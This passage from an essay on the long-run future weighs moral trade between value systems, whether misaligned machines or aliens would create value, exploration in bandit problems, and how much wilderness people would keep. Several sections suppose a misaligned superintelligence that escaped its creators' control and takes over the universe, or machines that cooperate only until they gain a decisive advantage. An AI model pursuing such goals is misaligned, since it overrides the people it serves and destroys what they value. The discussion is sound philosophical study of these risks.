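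A small party with linear values gains much less. Suppose it holds 1 per cent of the resources and the other party holds 99 per cent. The larger party won't agree to a deal that leaves it below 0.99, so at most 5 per cent of all resources can go to the joint project, with the rest going to the larger party's favourite use. The smaller party then gets 0.04, which is four times what it would have had alone but far below 0.8.

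Similar values can make trade harder. Two groups that both care about worship but serve different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because nobody can worship both gods in the same act. Moorhouse and MacAskill think large gains from trade are unlikely when both sides have linear values and very particular ideas about the best use of resources. Factions of hedonists who disagree about which pleasure is perfect would be an example.

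Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes one kind of trade that can work even with linear values. A million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Suppose each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1, a galaxy of happy civilisations at 0.001 whoever creates it, and other people's simulations at 0. Acting alone, every owner chooses simulations and gets 1. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, every owner gets 1,000, though this is still only a thousandth of what an owner would get by ruling everything alone. A small overlap in values can therefore be worth a lot, provided that people can hold each other to the agreement.

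A fair division of the universe gives nothing to someone whose values no party represents. If machines that make staples, drawing pins and paperclips divided it among themselves, the result would be no better for people than a universe full of paperclips. Carlsmith makes this point against the hope that a world of many powerful machines would be safe just because no single machine ruled it. He argues that whatever is good needs some power of its own, at least enough to protect itself.

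Carlsmith has looked for reasons why a world of many powers might still be better for an outsider, and hasn't found a convincing one. Having more powers makes it more likely that one of them shares the outsider's values, but if value is very fragile, that power's values would need to match the outsider's almost exactly. Rivals might also keep one another from pursuing their goals to the extreme, or having to live together might lead them to produce something healthier. Carlsmith takes this last idea seriously, but doesn't see why the result should be better by the outsider's standards.

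### What could stop trade from working

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely route to a mostly-great future is for some people to reach the right moral view and then trade with everyone else. These arguments led MacAskill to raise his estimate of how good the future will be on average, if humanity survives, from below 1 per cent of the best feasible future to nearly 10 per cent. He has since settled on 5 to 10 per cent. In the summary, he says his optimism about trade leaves aside the risk of futures with vast suffering.

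An average of 5 per cent might reflect a small chance of a wonderful future and a large chance of a poor one, so it is weak evidence about the typical outcome. But a future actually worth 0.05 would be far above the zero point.

This route works only if enough people have the right aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind a minority of at least one in a million, or about 8,000 people today. They roughly guess that altruists with the right values would be about ten times as common among people with linear values as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were such an altruist, these altruists might hold about 1 per cent of the resources that people with linear values control. In the calculation above, trade turned such a share into 4 per cent of the attainable value.

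Concentrating power would make it less likely that anyone who held it had the right view. OscarD points out that it would also make it more likely that people with the right view held an unusually large share. Suppose one person in a hundred has that view. A single ruler chosen at random has a 1 per cent chance of having it, while a group of a hundred rulers has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one person who does. In both cases, the expected share of power held by people with the right view is 1 per cent. Spreading power is better only if the first small share does more good than later ones, as one would expect if trade works well. MacAskill replied that this was the argument he had intended.

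Threats could do more damage. If Omar cares about animals and Ruth doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over some of his resources. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. If good and bad things weigh equally, the future loses about 2 per cent of its value, half because those resources do no good and half because they do harm. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, the harm from that 1 per cent outweighs all the good the other 99 per cent can do, and the future is worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied threats closely and aren't sure everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

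A majority could also ban what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this with laws against psychedelic drugs, which some people value highly but most don't. Trade may also come too late if early decisions have already ruled out the best futures.

A critic in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* asks why, with so many obstacles, anyone should aim for a near-best future. The critic suggests that society could instead look for reliable improvements that lead to a very good future, if not the best one. The two goals can conflict, the critic adds, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome. Moorhouse agrees that maximising the chance of a great future could be a bad plan, for instance if it meant giving all power to a few people and hoping they chose well. He hopes that in practice the two approaches would lead to much the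 same actions, starting with keeping power from becoming too concentrated.

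## Whether minds with other goals would produce things of value anyway

Aliens or machines that inherited nothing from humans might still fill the future with good things, if they had their own reasons to make them. The usual argument is that novelty, curiosity and cooperation help with almost any goal, so perhaps every capable mind ends up with all three, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. If so, Yudkowsky's claim about inheritance would be wrong, and the fragility thesis, even if true, would matter much less.

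### Boredom as a means to something else

Critics and defenders of Yudkowsky have argued most about boredom. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* calls boredom a "universal instrumental value". An agent searching a large space of possibilities does badly if it keeps looking in the same place, so it needs some tendency to move on. The commenter thinks human boredom is roughly that tendency. On this view, Yudkowsky's repetitive minds are a special case because they have nothing left to search.

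Yudkowsky thinks the search would taper off in any case. A mind that wants only paperclips, for example, would at first put great effort into finding better ways to mine stars and make paperclips, since it would benefit from any improvement for the rest of time. As improvements got harder to find, it would think less and repeat its best method more. Aliens without a taste for novelty might likewise all play the most exciting level of the most exciting video game forever, perhaps while unconscious machines searched for a better one.

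Useful boredom also applies to different things than human boredom does. People don't tire of breathing or of thinking in general, but they tire of activities that no longer teach them anything, even if a few pixels change colour. One critic, who argues that useful boredom is enough, describes a gold-mining machine that never tires of digging holes but gets bored with unprofitable research. Many people would want a good future to have minds that tire of digging holes but not of unprofitable research.

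The economist Robin Hanson wonders whether the boredom described in the essay is typical of humans or particular to Yudkowsky. Many people seem content to win in the same way year after year, and when they want a new car, it is often for status. Others reply that these people don't eat the same meal every day or watch the same film on every trip to the cinema, so their lives are less repetitive than they look. If Hanson is even partly right, people value novelty for its own sake less than Yudkowsky thinks, and a future without novelty would lose less value.

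### How much exploring pays

A bandit problem makes it possible to calculate how much exploration is useful. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which pays out at random with an average the agent doesn't know. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) describes the conflict between exploring, which means choosing in order to learn more about the options, and exploiting, which means choosing whatever brings the highest payoff.

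In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much exploring an agent needs if it is to do well whichever option turns out to be best. If the agent makes T choices, the average number of times it tries an inferior option is at least about

ln T / D,

where D measures how easily the option's payouts can be told apart from those of the best option. The formula becomes exact only as T grows without limit. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), researchers have found methods that need only a constant multiple of this many trials, and some match it. When payouts follow bell curves with the same spread σ, and the averages differ by Δ, *Modeling Human Decision-making in Generalized Gaussian Multi-armed Bandits* (2013) gives

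D = Δ²/2σ².

Suppose there are ten options, and D is 0.1 for each of the nine inferior ones. If their yields follow bell curves, each of the nine yields about 0.45 standard deviations less on average than the best option.

| Total choices | Trials of each inferior option | Trials of all nine | Share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92 | about 830 | 8% |
| 1 million | 138 | about 1,240 | 0.12% |
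| 1 billion | 207 | about 1,900 | 0.0002% |
| 1 trillion | 276 | about 2,500 | 0.00000025% |

The agent never completely stops exploring, but the share of its time it spends exploring falls towards zero. In a billion choices, it picks the same option more than 99.999 per cent of the time. Making the options harder to tell apart only delays this. Halving the gap in average payout quadruples the number of exploratory trials, to about 7,500 in a billion. If two very different options were equally good, the agent would lose nothing by alternating between them, but it would have no reason to.

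This assumes that the same ten options are always available and that their averages never change. If the averages were instead reshuffled after every 10,000 choices, and the agent noticed at once and started again, it would spend about 8 per cent of its time exploring for as long as the reshuffling continued.

A steady supply of new options has a similar effect. If one new option appeared for every thousand choices, and ruling each one out took about 200 trials, exploring would take up a fifth of the agent's time. But a new option is worth trying only if it might beat the best one so far. An agent that already makes paperclips almost as efficiently as physics allows has little to gain from another method.

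In the long run, then, the question is whether a powerful mind would keep meeting new problems. One critic of Yudkowsky thinks it would, because mathematics contains problems that no general method can solve, and some of them might matter for filling the universe with paperclips. An opponent replies that a mind needs answers only to the particular cases it meets, and can often avoid the hard ones. The opponent adds that in games, beginners have few coherent strategies and good players have many, but perfect play often uses very few. For example, Elden Ring is a video game that offers even experts hours of challenges, but players have finished it in under seven minutes, largely by twitching in place to exploit a flaw in the software.

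Working out such a trick may be fascinating, but only the first time. The laws of physics presumably won't change, so a mind with mature technology and no rivals would be in much the same position as the agent with ten fixed options. Rivals would be the most likely source of lasting change.

### The argument from competition

Phil Goetz, a commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 essay, argues that competition among minds would preserve boredom. Parrots, dogs, cats and humans seem to get bored, he says, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to have larger brains, longer lives, fewer offspring and more varied surroundings. They have to adapt by learning, whereas species with short lives and many offspring can rely more on natural selection.

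Goetz argues that if many intelligent minds keep competing, they will keep changing one another's surroundings, and only minds that keep learning will stay powerful. He therefore expects value systems that evolved in competition to be acceptable to humans far more often than value systems that somebody wrote as a fixed list of final goals. He would study how competition produces curiosity, consciousness and affection, and try to keep the future within the conditions that favour them.

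His evidence about animals is thin. He admits that he mostly judged which animals don't mind boredom by how little they move, and all of them share ancestors with the animals that do mind it. But his main point is good. Yudkowsky's repetitive futures require a mind that no longer has to compete. Another commenter agreed that relentless pursuit of a slightly wrong goal would probably make the universe dull, but added that only a mind with an overwhelming advantage could pursue it so relentlessly.

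Competition does not clearly favour the things people care about, though. It rewards learning, but a mind could learn constantly without enjoying it. Thinking also takes time and resources, and in contests between simple computer programs, the winner is often one that copies itself quickly and destroys its opponents before they can react. One commenter under the 2009 essay predicted that minds which care about their individual identity would lose to minds which don't. Competition might also end, either because one rival wins or because the rivals agree to divide the universe and leave one another alone, and any mind that remained could then settle into its favourite routine.

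Cooperation has the same weakness. Almost any mind has reason to trade with others that have something to offer or could fight back. Nate Soares imagines ant-like aliens who would gladly murder humans and lay eggs in their corpses, but who trade peacefully because humans are too well defended. Their cooperation is real and useful, but it would stop as soon as they gained a decisive advantage.

Kindness to the powerless brings no such advantage. *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* summarizes Yudkowsky's view as being that human kindness depended on many accidents of history. On this account, aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being nice, and minds produced by machine learning almost none.

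### How human values arose at all

In a comment on the 2009 essay, Hanson also asked whether human values arose by extreme luck, given how rare good values are supposed to be among possible minds. If they didn't, evolution can apparently produce good values without copying them from anywhere, and perhaps it could do so again.

Yudkowsky answered that the luck is an illusion. People judge the path evolution took by the values it gave them, so they find that it led somewhere good. A species with quite different values would be just as impressed by its own history. This explains why we shouldn't be surprised to approve of human values, but it doesn't show how often evolution produces similar values.

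Later in the same discussion, Yudkowsky gave rough estimates.

| Feature | Chance that an evolved alien species has it | Chance that a paperclip maximiser has it |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
| A humanlike boredom that wants a steady trickle of novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humour | Low | Low |

The paperclip maximiser here arose from self-improving code, or from a program that people wrote carelessly and then lost control of. Yudkowsky thinks evolution finds pleasure and pain easily, because learning from rewards is simpler than planning ahead. Boredom may come from how nervous systems get used to things. One critic fairly complained that he gave almost no other supporting argument.

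The estimates give more reason for hope than the essay does. If aliens usually feel pleasure and quite often want novelty, a future that inherits nothing from humans could still contain two of the things Yudkowsky most fears losing. Hedonists should expect many alien civilisations to contain something worthwhile, but whether they contain much of it depends on whether the aliens try to make more.

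### Whether moral truth would bring different minds together

Perhaps there are moral truths that any good enough reasoner would discover. A paperclip maximiser might then realise that paperclips are pointless and pursue something better. If so, a mind's initial values would matter much less.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, call moral facts stance-independent if they hold regardless of anyone's attitudes, and stance-dependent if they depend on the attitudes of those who make moral judgements. If moral facts are stance-dependent, species with different evolutionary histories could have different moral facts, and two such species could reason perfectly and still never agree.

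Even if moral facts don't depend on anyone's attitudes, a mind could know them and not act on them. Some philosophers deny this, holding that nobody sincerely judges an act to be wrong without being at least slightly motivated to avoid it. On their view, an unmoved machine hasn't made a moral judgement. But whether or not we call it moral judgement, the machine could still know which acts the true moral theory forbids and predict what a good person would do, without having any motive to act that way.

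Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence that maximises paperclips would have no reason to reject its goal as wrong and rewrite it, since it chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips, and giving up the goal would lead to fewer. Soares makes the same point about people. If a pile of sand on a distant planet happened to spell out a set of values in Morse code, humans would have no reason to adopt them. A moral realist may be right that moral truths have an authority that sand lacks, but still needs to explain how this authority would change the behaviour of a mind that doesn't already care about it.

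Some minds do care about being right. A machine that aimed to do whatever is truly good, or one that was unsure of its own goals, might change course on hearing a strong moral argument. Evolutionary debunking arguments, which use the origins of people's values to cast doubt on them, are a good test of where this could lead. In an example that Dale and Saad adapt from the philosopher Richard Joyce, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunkers say that natural selection acted like that pill, because it rewarded values that helped people reproduce, whether or not those values were correct.

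This argument weakens the case for insisting that future minds inherit their values from humans. If human values are mostly a by-product of reproduction, a future that preserves them could be preserving mistakes. But the argument gives no reason to expect better values from aliens, who would have evolved too, or from machines that learned their values from people. In its broadest form, it leaves nobody with a way to correct their values, since choosing a method of correction would require a value judgement that is equally suspect.

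More modest versions debunk only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for selfishness but not for impartial benevolence. If they are right, reasoners with very different histories might each discard their selfish leanings and converge on benevolence. But the same reasoning could also lead different minds to different conclusions. Dale and Saad warn that a machine could take it too far. After learning to reject human prejudice against other species as a kind of tribalism, it might also reject the special importance of friends and family.

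Dale and Saad also separate debunking arguments by whether they imply that human values are disastrously wrong or only approximate the truth. In the second case, a machine that followed human values would miss the ideal but stay within tolerable limits. This conclusion depends on the strong fragility thesis being false for errors of this kind.

Moral truth can make a future that doesn't inherit human values good only if such truths exist, the mind in charge discovers them, and it then acts on them. Someone who gave each step an even chance, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, would put the chance of all three at one in eight. Those odds are too low to rely on, but they would make the average value of such a future well above that of extinction, unless the failures were worse than extinction.

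### Which successors might be good enough

Paul Christiano, a researcher known for training AI systems with human feedback, has asked which machines with goals of their own would be good to have in charge. He calls a machine a good successor if he would rather hand it the universe than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of a machine aligned with human wishes. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth at least 90 per cent as much as the aligned machine's. A machine could fail this test and still create a great deal of value.

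Christiano warns against assuming that our creations will turn out well because we think of them as our children. He says it would be just as accurate to compare them with corporations, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of something like profit. He also treats whether a machine's welfare matters and whether it wants good things as separate questions, since a conscious machine might deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the universe.

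Christiano does think some good successors are possible. In an example he calls implausible, people simulate evolution until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own, then show it the real world and hand over control. If humanity is a typical product of evolution, this civilisation has much the same claim to the universe as humanity. Christiano appeals to the golden rule, since humans in a simulation would want their simulators to do the same for them. The simulators would first test whether the new civilisation would make the same offer to others, to avoid rewarding ruthless civilisations.

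The example depends on how much a species' value varies with the details of its history. Christiano asks whether life from a simulation with planets 10 per cent smaller would be less valuable, and doubts that such details matter much. A commenter replies that human values are fragile, so a good successor would have to come from a process that roughly copies them, and that rerunning evolution might be such a process. If so, even this successor might have something like human values, because it evolved under similar conditions.

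Christiano guesses that if people build an unaligned machine, the value of what it does on its own terms would make up for 25 per cent of the expected value lost. He says more thought could lower this to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. His guess conflicts with the claim that a future without human inheritance contains almost nothing of worth, but he accepts that the claim could be right. He would still much rather build an aligned machine, because people could then take their time before making any irreversible choice.

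### Value as a by-product

Matthew Barnett, who argued that GPT-4's grasp of ethics counted against MIRI's view, is more optimistic than Christiano. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he takes the position of a total utilitarian and asks whether machines with other goals would do worse than humans. He thinks wanting paperclips is no sillier than wanting a luxury wristwatch, and that a conscious machine might take satisfaction in making paperclips. He expects sophisticated minds to be conscious fairly often, arguing that octopuses and humans are probably both conscious even though their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived over 530 million years ago.

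Barnett also expects machines that learn from human writing to absorb many human ideas about what matters. And few humans are total utilitarians, so leaving humans in charge wouldn't maximise happiness either. He concludes that, for a utilitarian, making machines share human preferences could be good, bad or roughly neutral.

A critic in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* replies that nearly all the value in the future would come from people or machines trying to create it. A mind that produces happiness while pursuing something else would make far less of it than one that set out to fill galaxies with happy lives. Even two minds that tried to create good experiences might disagree about which are best. The critic thinks that, by one mind's standards, the other could easily get less than a hundredth as much value from the same computing power. Barnett answers that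 a machine that makes itself intensely happy for selfish reasons adds just as much happiness as one that does so for others.

Both can be right, since Barnett's machines could create an enormous amount of good while missing most of the good that was possible. That would support only the weak fragility thesis. For their future to be near the zero point, the machines would have to be unconscious, or their experiences would have to be neutral or bad.

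Another commenter explains why a utilitarian might still prefer humans. Suppose there are a million possible moral outlooks, and humans and machines each hold a random thousand of them, except that the human thousand is known to include yours. If each group gives its outlooks equal weight, yours gets a thousandth of the weight among humans but, on average, only a millionth among machines. This assumes that outlooks slightly different from yours are of no use to you, and much of the fragility debate is about whether that is true.

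### Soares's ranking

Soares ranks futures by who shapes them. He puts humans helped by a fully aligned superintelligence first, then humans who never build one but keep control of their part of the universe, then a randomly chosen alien species, and finally a misaligned machine. He suspects that value drops by a large factor at each step, even excluding the cruellest aliens and those that want something like paperclips, though he calls this a vague intuition.

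He doesn't suggest stopping at the second step. If humans could never build superintelligence, he gives a 50 per cent chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower them, a 30 per cent chance that a misaligned machine built by aliens would, and only a 20 per cent chance that humans would keep control.

Soares thinks a future run by a random alien species would on average be much better than an empty universe, although far worse than one run by humans. He expects evolution to give aliens some recognisable concerns. But he puts the odds at two or three to one against many advanced alien species being sentient, and gives about a one in four chance that his thinking on this contains a huge mistake. To show that a process can be powerful without being conscious, he imagines a time machine that has no thoughts but fills the universe with paperclips by trying random actions and resetting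 the universe until it succeeds.

Overlap with human concerns can also make an alien future worse. An alien that knows nothing of pain has no reason to cause it, while one that feels pain might enjoy inflicting it. Soares therefore expects both the best and the worst alien futures to come from conscious species, but he thinks futures worse than nothing are fairly rare.

He expects less from misaligned machines because evolution didn't shape their goals. Barnett would reply that human writing shaped them. Learning from people could give a machine more in common with them than evolution gives aliens, but only if its goals, and not just its knowledge, come from what it learned.

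Soares doesn't say how large the drops are, and their size decides which fragility thesis his ranking supports. If value fell by a factor of 10 at each step, the alien future would be worth 0.01 of the top human future, and the machine's would be worth 0.001. If it fell by a factor of 100, they would be worth 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the top future is a best feasible one, 0.000001 is also the value given earlier to a thousand happy years for ten billion people. Soares expects a misaligned machine to leave a "valueless wasteland", which requires a final drop much steeper than a factor of 100.

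## How much wilderness people would keep in a future that goes well for them

Soares puts futures that humans control at the top of his ranking, but people in control might still leave much of the universe unused. Many people love wild places, and they could keep a great many in a human-favourable future, where humans survive, prosper and decide what happens to resources. Some might be living wilderness, meaning ecosystems where people leave wild animals to fend for themselves. Others would be lifeless wilderness, such as planets, asteroids and stars that nobody touches.

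Michael Dickens, who writes about animal welfare and AI, argued in March 2026 that people would keep rather little living wilderness. He was contributing to the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026), which discussed whether a future that goes well for humans would also go well for animals. Dickens grants that many people value nature. But they also want good lives for themselves, their friends and their descendants, and these wants compete because the reachable universe is finite. He thinks people have usually given up nature when forced to choose. Far less land is untouched today than one or two hundred years ago, and conservationists are still struggling. He therefore doubts that people will devote a significant percentage of the universe to wild animals, though he isn't sure that the argument is decisive.

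### Whether past land use is a good guide

Dickens is right about the past. In 2018, James Watson and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that people had modified 77 per cent of the land outside Antarctica and 87 per cent of the ocean. Between 1993 and 2009, an area of wild land larger than India disappeared.

But most of the people who cleared land needed food, fuel or money and had few other ways to get them. Farmers had cleared most of southern New England by the middle of the nineteenth century. Then better farmland opened up farther west, people found work in towns, and the forest grew back over most of the region. New Englanders no longer needed the fields, even if they cared no more about trees than their grandparents had.

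Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar concession in *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They say that people often choose other things over nature when they can't have both, but that this may only reflect the limits of human technology.

In *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That* (2026), Dickens also warns against projecting present habits into a future with superintelligent machines. He criticises animal activists who expect today's laws and politics to survive in a world of digital minds and Dyson spheres (structures that capture most of a star's light). By the same reasoning, land use in 1826 is presumably a poor guide to such a world. One commenter replied that the future could also disappoint, since somebody in 1965 would have been surprised that people would carry powerful computers in their pockets but travel no further than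 the Moon.

The part of the argument about competing wants doesn't depend on history, but it does assume that people's other wants grow as fast as their resources. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much. People who used a million times as much energy as today would still need only one part in twenty million of the Sun's output. If that satisfied them, they could leave most of the Solar System wild even without caring about wilderness.

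So Dickens's argument depends on somebody wanting the rest, and somebody probably would. A few people who wanted as many descendants as possible, or as much happiness as possible, could use every star they owned.

### How much nature people protect now

Recent politics fits Dickens's account less well than the history of farming does. In December 2022, governments agreed to conserve 30 per cent of Earth's land and 30 per cent of its seas by 2030. The official tally in 2024 was 17.6 per cent of land and inland waters and 8.4 per cent of the ocean (International Union for Conservation of Nature [IUCN], 2024). The ocean figure reached 10 per cent in April 2026, six years after the deadline governments had set for that level (IUCN, *World reaches milestone for nature*, 2026).

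The true figure for land may be higher. Anthropocene Magazine's *We're way closer to protecting 30% of the planet than we knew* (2026) describes a study by Helen O'Neill and 35 colleagues, who counted places that the official database leaves out and estimated that 26.8 per cent of all land is in some kind of conservation area. More than a quarter of this is land that might qualify but that no government has formally recognised, such as sites sacred to Indigenous groups. Veja's *Mundo está mais perto da meta de proteger 30% das terras* reports that the data are from 2022 and cover 25 countries and territories with about a tenth of the world's land. The world total is therefore an extrapolation.

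All these figures overstate how much is wild. Many conservation areas allow sustainable resource use, and some protection exists only on paper. Infobae's *Proteger el 30% del planeta para 2030 es posible* (2026) reports an assessment that found 3.5 per cent of the ocean to be effectively protected. Officially, 33 per cent of mangroves are protected, but only 0.3 per cent are protected effectively.

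Governments also tend to protect land that few people want. O'Neill and her colleagues found that polar and alpine regions, which are mostly ice and rock, have far more than their share of conservation areas, while grasslands, deserts and temperate forests fall short of 30 per cent. This supports Dickens on valuable land. But most of the universe is more like a glacier than a wheat field. If people have as little use for distant asteroids as they now have for glaciers, they could protect vast numbers of asteroids and give up almost nothing.

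### What people say they would pay

People will pay something for nature they never expect to see. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Richard Carson and colleagues asked a national sample of Americans what they would pay to prevent another such spill. The median household offered a single payment of about $31, which came to $2.8 billion across the country.

People seem to care less about how much nature they get for the money. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. Many later surveys have found that people would pay more to protect more, but usually much less than in proportion.

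If people want wilderness the way these respondents wanted to save birds, they would be nearly as happy with one wild planet as with a million. The respondents' answers are better evidence for Dickens's conclusion than past land use is, because they suggest that demand for nature levels off even when people can afford more. But the payments were imaginary, and the respondents may have had no clear picture of 200,000 birds. The answers also describe the average respondent, who may have little influence on the outcome if a few people care about wilderness far more than everyone else.

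In *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) measured how these payments change with income, using 735 pairs of incomes and payments from 396 studies of what ecosystems do for people. They found an income elasticity of about 0.6, so people with 10 per cent more income would pay about 6 per cent more for the same small improvement.

As people get richer, nature's share of their spending must shrink if the amount of nature is fixed, but it need not shrink if they can add more. People ten times as rich would pay about four times as much for one more hectare of wild land. If a hectare costs no more than before, they will keep adding hectares until the next one isn't worth its price. How many they add depends on how nature combines with other goods. Under the formula given earlier for combining valued features, with ρ set at 0.4 to match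 the elasticity of 0.6, they would end up with ten times as many hectares, and nature's share of their resources would not change. The elasticity that Drupp and colleagues measured is therefore compatible with a shrinking share on a crowded planet, but also with a constant share in an empty galaxy where people can keep adding wild land.

### What happens to the share as people get richer

A simple model shows how much depends on the relation between income and spending. Suppose total spending on wilderness, including the value of whatever people give up by leaving a place alone, grows as income to the power ε. If people start by devoting a share s of their resources to wilderness and their income then grows by a factor g, the new share is

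s × g^(ε − 1).

The table starts from a share of 1 per cent, which is only an illustration.

| ε | Income grows a thousandfold | Income grows a millionfold | Income grows a billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06% | 0.004% | 0.0003% |
| 0.8 | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.016% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 4% | 16% | 63% |

If income rises a millionfold, the share is about 250 times as large when ε is 1.2 as when it is 0.8. No survey could measure ε accurately enough to make the forecast useful. The elasticity of 0.6 from the surveys is also not an estimate of ε, because it concerns the price people would pay for a fixed amount.

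The model also assumes that ε never changes, which can't always be right. With ε at 1.4, people whose resources grew a millionfold would spend 251 per cent of them on wilderness, so ε has to fall at some point. It might fall early, once people have protected every place they love. Average incomes in the richest countries today are roughly a hundred times those in the poorest, so nobody has observed how people choose over anything like a millionfold range.

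People today may also want some wilderness for things that technology could supply in other ways. They protect forests partly for clean water, and mangroves partly to shield coasts from storms. A civilisation that could build whole habitats would hardly need forests or mangroves for these purposes. But wilderness might become a luxury that people want more of once they have everything else, as many already do with holidays and art.

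A small share could still be a huge amount of wilderness. If the galaxy has a hundred billion stars, 0.06 per cent of them is about 60 million.

### Who gets to decide

Average attitudes could be a poor guide for another reason, which is that people differ. Suppose resources belong to many holders in equal amounts. Of these, 4 per cent love wilderness and keep 90 per cent of what they own wild, and the rest keep 1 per cent. The total is

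0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 1% = 4.56%.

Nearly four-fifths of this wilderness belongs to the 4 per cent. If they owned 20 per cent of all resources instead of 4 per cent, the total would be about 19 per cent, even if no one's tastes changed. The result depends just as heavily on the rule for making decisions.

| How people decide | Share of resources kept wild |
|---|---|
| Each holder decides about their own property | 4.6% |
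| The majority decides for everyone | 1% |
| One holder, chosen at random, decides for everyone | 1%, with a 4% chance of 90% |
| Wilderness-lovers can veto any development | Up to 90% |
| Wilderness-lovers trade nearby resources for remote ones | 12% to 21% |

A veto has such a large effect because it makes wilderness the default. Antarctica, which is nearly a tenth of Earth's land, has something like this veto. In 1991 the countries that run the Antarctic Treaty signed a protocol that bans mining there, and until 2048 any one of the treaty's voting members can block a change to the ban. But nobody was making much money from Antarctic minerals at the time, whereas a majority that wanted to develop 99 per cent of everything would have good reason not to grant a veto over the whole universe. If it had already granted one, it could offer to buy it back. People who cared nothing for wilderness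 might then threaten to use their own vetoes to get paid.

The last row illustrates the trade between value systems discussed earlier. Suppose half of all resources are nearby and half are remote, and everyone owns the same mix. Developers value a remote unit at a tenth of a nearby one, but wilderness-lovers don't mind where their wilderness is. If the wilderness-lovers swap nine-tenths of their nearby property at a rate of five remote units for one nearby unit, both sides gain and about 12 per cent of all resources stay wild. At a rate of just under ten to one, 21 per cent would stay wild. Such trade could preserve much more wilderness than its supporters' share of wealth would suggest, but mostly in remote places that developers value little.

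Remoteness isn't enough to get a place protected. By April 2026, governments had protected 23.2 per cent of national waters but only 1.7 per cent of the more remote ocean beyond them, according to Yüksel (2026), in *Više od deset posto svjetskih okeana pod zaštitom*. Countries have clear authority over their own waters, but the first treaty devoted to protecting marine life in the open ocean, which includes a way to set up reserves, came into force only in January 2026. Likewise, people who want wilderness can't trade for a distant star system if nobody has the right to sell it or the power to keep others out.

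### Leaving seven-eighths of the Solar System wild

Some people have already proposed reserves on this scale. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (Elvis and Milligan, 2019), by an astronomer and a philosopher, argues for a "one-eighth principle". As long as the economy keeps growing exponentially, humanity should use at most an eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material and leave the rest wild. The Sun doesn't count as exploitable, and Jupiter might not either, because its gravity makes material hard to remove.

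They chose an eighth because an exponentially growing economy that uses an eighth of everything has only three doublings left, to a quarter, a half and then the whole. At 3.5 per cent growth a year, roughly the rate at which iron use has grown since the early Industrial Revolution, each doubling takes 20 years. People would have 60 years to stop the growth before they ran out.

Elvis and Milligan calculate that an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore. A millionfold increase is 20 doublings, so at 3.5 per cent growth people would reach the limit in about 400 years. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but using it would add only about 60 years. The much more distant Oort cloud of comets would add about 80 more.

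These dates depend on the growth rate. At 10 per cent a year, an economy doubles about every seven years, so it would grow a millionfold in less than 150 years and use up the last seven-eighths in about 22 years. If powerful AI sped up growth further, people would have very little time to notice the limit and act on it.

The principle is less restrictive than it may seem. It applies to the total, so people could mine one asteroid completely and leave others alone. Its loose definition of wilderness lets people visit and study a place as long as they don't stay or exploit it. Elvis and Milligan mainly want to keep humanity from running out of resources, and they think it might be reasonable to set the principle aside if growth stopped or people found a reliable way to stop it whenever they liked. So people could follow the principle for centuries and then use up the rest.

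The arithmetic is more useful as a forecast than the principle. Most of the Solar System will probably stay wild for the next century or two because using it takes time. Whether it stays wild after that could depend on rules that people make long before they need them. Elvis and Milligan expect such limits to be much easier to adopt now, before any business depends on exceeding them. A large reserve could last this way even if most people didn't care much about wilderness, as in Antarctica.

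### Keeping Earth and using the rest

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose a very different division. They would preserve Earth and some region around it for humans and other existing life, and rearrange the rest of the reachable universe to produce as much moral value as possible. They leave open where the boundary should be and what counts as value.

They present this mainly as a compromise between people who want to keep things roughly as they are and people who want to make the best possible use of everything. Neither side gives up much, as in the earlier example of two groups dividing up the galaxies. People have sent only five probes out of the Solar System, and if humanity could reach a billion galaxies, preserving the whole Milky Way would use a billionth of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2014, when he considered turning almost everything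 outside the Milky Way into matter that produces as much pleasure as possible.

A future could satisfy both proposals. People could leave seven-eighths of the Solar System wild, preserve every wild place that anyone has ever loved, and still use nearly all of the universe for something else. If most people who love nature love particular places, or just want some wilderness to exist, they would probably settle for about this much, because they would have little reason to use their bargaining power to protect galaxies they will never see.

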